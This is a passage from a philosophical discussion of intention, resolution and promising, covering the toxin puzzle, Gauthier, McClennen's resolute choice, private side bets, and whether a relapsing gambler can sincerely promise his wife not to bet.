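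Suppose he would pay $10,000 to avoid the illness. If he intends to drink and does so, he ends up $990,000 better off. If he never forms the intention, he gets nothing. He would do best to form the intention and then not drink, but he can't plan to do that, because someone who plans not to drink doesn't intend to drink. Gauthier (1994), *Assure and Threaten*, tests a plan by whether carrying it out will leave him better off than if he had never made it. By this test he should drink, because $990,000 is better than nothing.

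Gauthier's test allows people to abandon some plans. Parfit (2001), in *Bombs and Coconuts, or Rational Irrationality*, imagines a man on a desert island who trains himself to ignore threats so that his companion can't enslave him. In a momentary lapse, the companion threatens to blow them both up unless the man hands over a coconut. Gauthier once accepted that it would be rational to ignore the threat and die, because the disposition had been worth acquiring. His later view, as MacIntosh (2022) reports it in *Assure and Threaten*, is that it is never rational for someone to act on an intention if they expect to end up worse off than if they had never formed it. On this view, the man can hand over the coconut if he thinks death is worse than servitude.

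Levy objects that Gauthier wrongly compares drinking with never having formed the intention to drink. By tomorrow afternoon that alternative is gone, and the gambler can only choose between keeping $1 million in good health and keeping it while ill. Gauthier judges the plan by its results, and if we judge the act in the same way, drinking is irrational even though the plan was rational. Levy sees no contradiction in a rational plan with an irrational part. Drinking doesn't become rational just because it would be useful for the gambler to believe tonight that it will be.

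Bales and Handfield raise another problem, which they credit to David Velleman. Gauthier holds that the right standards of rationality are those it would be rational to choose. But we already need a standard to say which choice would be rational, so the argument is circular.

McClennen calls his alternative "resolute choice" and contrasts it with two other ways of planning. Suppose the gambler has to walk past the casino on payday with his wages. A myopic planner intends to walk past, ignores that he will feel differently at the door, and loses the money. A sophisticated planner foresees this and pays his brother $50 to collect the wages for him. A resolute planner decides to walk past, does so because he decided to, and saves the $50. McClennen's case for resolution is largely that people who can manage it do better by their own standards, since they don't have to spend resources on constraining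 themselves.

That is a good reason to want to be resolute. It is less clearly a reason for the sophisticated planner to try to be resolute this Friday, if he knows from experience that he will go into the casino. The wages case also differs from the toxin case in an important way, because the gambler who walks past the casino still gets the rent money he resolved for, while someone who drinks the toxin gets nothing by drinking it.

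Bales and Handfield emphasize this difference, although they think resolutions do provide reasons. If a teacher resolves to mark essays until midnight to meet a deadline and finishes at eleven, she should stop. By the same logic, even someone who takes resolutions seriously as reasons, and who managed to resolve to drink the toxin, should drop the resolution once the money has arrived.

### A private side bet

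The gambler might try promising himself that he will drink. Levy replies that a promise to oneself creates no moral obligation here, because the gambler made it only to get rich and nobody suffers if he breaks it. At most it gives him a practical reason to drink, which the pain outweighs. Kavka allows that a self-promise might help "strange people" who take pride in never releasing themselves from such promises.

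A more promising idea is to stake his trust in himself, which Ainslie has called a private side bet. If he backs out, he will find it harder to believe his own resolutions, including the one about gambling. Suppose this trust is worth $15,000 to him and he would lose all of it by backing out. Then his reason to drink outweighs the $10,000 illness. He can foresee this tonight, so he can intend to drink.

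This gives him an ordinary forward-looking reason to drink, so it changes the case more than it refutes Kavka's argument. The contract rules out external incentives, and self-trust isn't external, so he may well be entitled to the money. Mele considers a stricter version in which the gambler must also be convinced at midnight that he will have no reason to drink, a condition he can't meet if he has a side bet.

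It is also doubtful that so much self-trust is at stake. Declining to make himself ill after the money has arrived isn't much like giving in to a craving, and he could easily tell the two apart. Declining would damage his confidence only if he saw it as a failure, which he probably would only if he already thought he ought to carry out his intentions. The side bet therefore strengthens an intention he already respects, but it may not create that respect. The side bet also fails if he knows this is the last resolution he will ever make.

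Of the four men, the frightened one can't win the money, because the contract removes the penalties. The man with a trained horror of backing out might, since he could expect to drink much as Ted does. The man who relies on self-prediction could win if he honestly thought that backing out would endanger his recovery. The fourth could win only if he thought that his resolution still bound him after serving its purpose, which most of us would call rule-worship.

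### Promising against the evidence

The gambler's wife wants him to promise never to bet again. He has made her this promise five times and broken it within a year each time. May he sincerely promise again?

There is a simple argument that it is wrong for the gambler to promise his wife that he won't bet. A sincere promisor believes he will do what he promises, and beliefs should fit the evidence. The evidence is that he will probably bet, so if he promises, he is deceiving either her or himself. If Mele's suggestion about belief is right, he may not even be able to intend to keep the promise. Sun makes the milder point that it may be foolish to expect much of a person with a bad record, whether he is making a promise or a resolution.

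He could promise only to try. But his wife didn't ask him to try, and he would be giving himself an excuse in advance.

In *Authority and Estrangement* (2001), Richard Moran uses Sartre's gambler to distinguish two attitudes a person can take to his own future. He can ask what he is likely to do, as a psychologist might ask about a patient, or he can ask what to do. When he makes up his mind, he normally settles what he will do rather than discovering it from his record. Moran thinks that a gambler who treats his resolution only as a fact about his psychology, and waits to see whether it will hold, is evading a decision that is his to make. So in the case of the promise, he can't rely on his record to answer his wife's question.

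Moran doesn't deny that the record is real, so the difficulty remains partly unsolved. The gambler can decide not to bet and still know that he failed to keep five earlier decisions. He needs to know what to believe when the two attitudes lead to different answers.

In *Evidence and Agency* (2015), Berislav Marušić argues that if an action is up to us, we can rationally believe we will do it because we have good reason to, even when the evidence suggests a serious chance of failure. A person who promises to stay married for life can know the divorce statistics and still sincerely say that he will. He couldn't say on the same grounds that his horse will win a race, because that isn't up to him. On this view, the gambler can sincerely promise not to bet if abstaining is up to him and he takes his reasons for it seriously.

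An obvious objection is that this is a form of wishful thinking. Marušić can answer that a wishful thinker believes something because it would be nice if it were true, while the gambler believes he won't bet because he has decided not to, for good reasons. But he made the same decision for the same reasons on each of the last five occasions. His record already includes such decisions, so an outside observer wouldn't think this one makes him more likely to abstain.

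It is also unclear how far quitting is up to him. Nobody forces him into the casino, but his five relapses are evidence about what he can do as well as what he has chosen to do. Marušić's view has to distinguish what is very difficult for a person from what is impossible for him, and that distinction is hardest to make in cases of addiction.

Precautions create a further problem. The gambler ought to give his wife his bank card, and it would be reckless to refuse because he believes he won't bet. Marušić could say that someone who has seriously decided to do something difficult will look for ways to make it easier. That seems right, but to know which precautions are worth taking, the gambler has to consider how he is likely to fail, so he needs the prediction he set aside when he made the promise.

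Self-prediction makes the simple argument less decisive, though. If his confidence affects what he does, a record of failure may show only what happens when he expects to fail. In that case, sincerely believing that he will keep the promise could help him keep it. The belief is much less likely to help if he was just as confident the last five times.

His wife can trust him, which is different from relying on a prediction that he will keep his promise, and her trust may give him another reason to stay at home. But she also has to pay the rent, so she can reasonably accept the promise and still keep the card.
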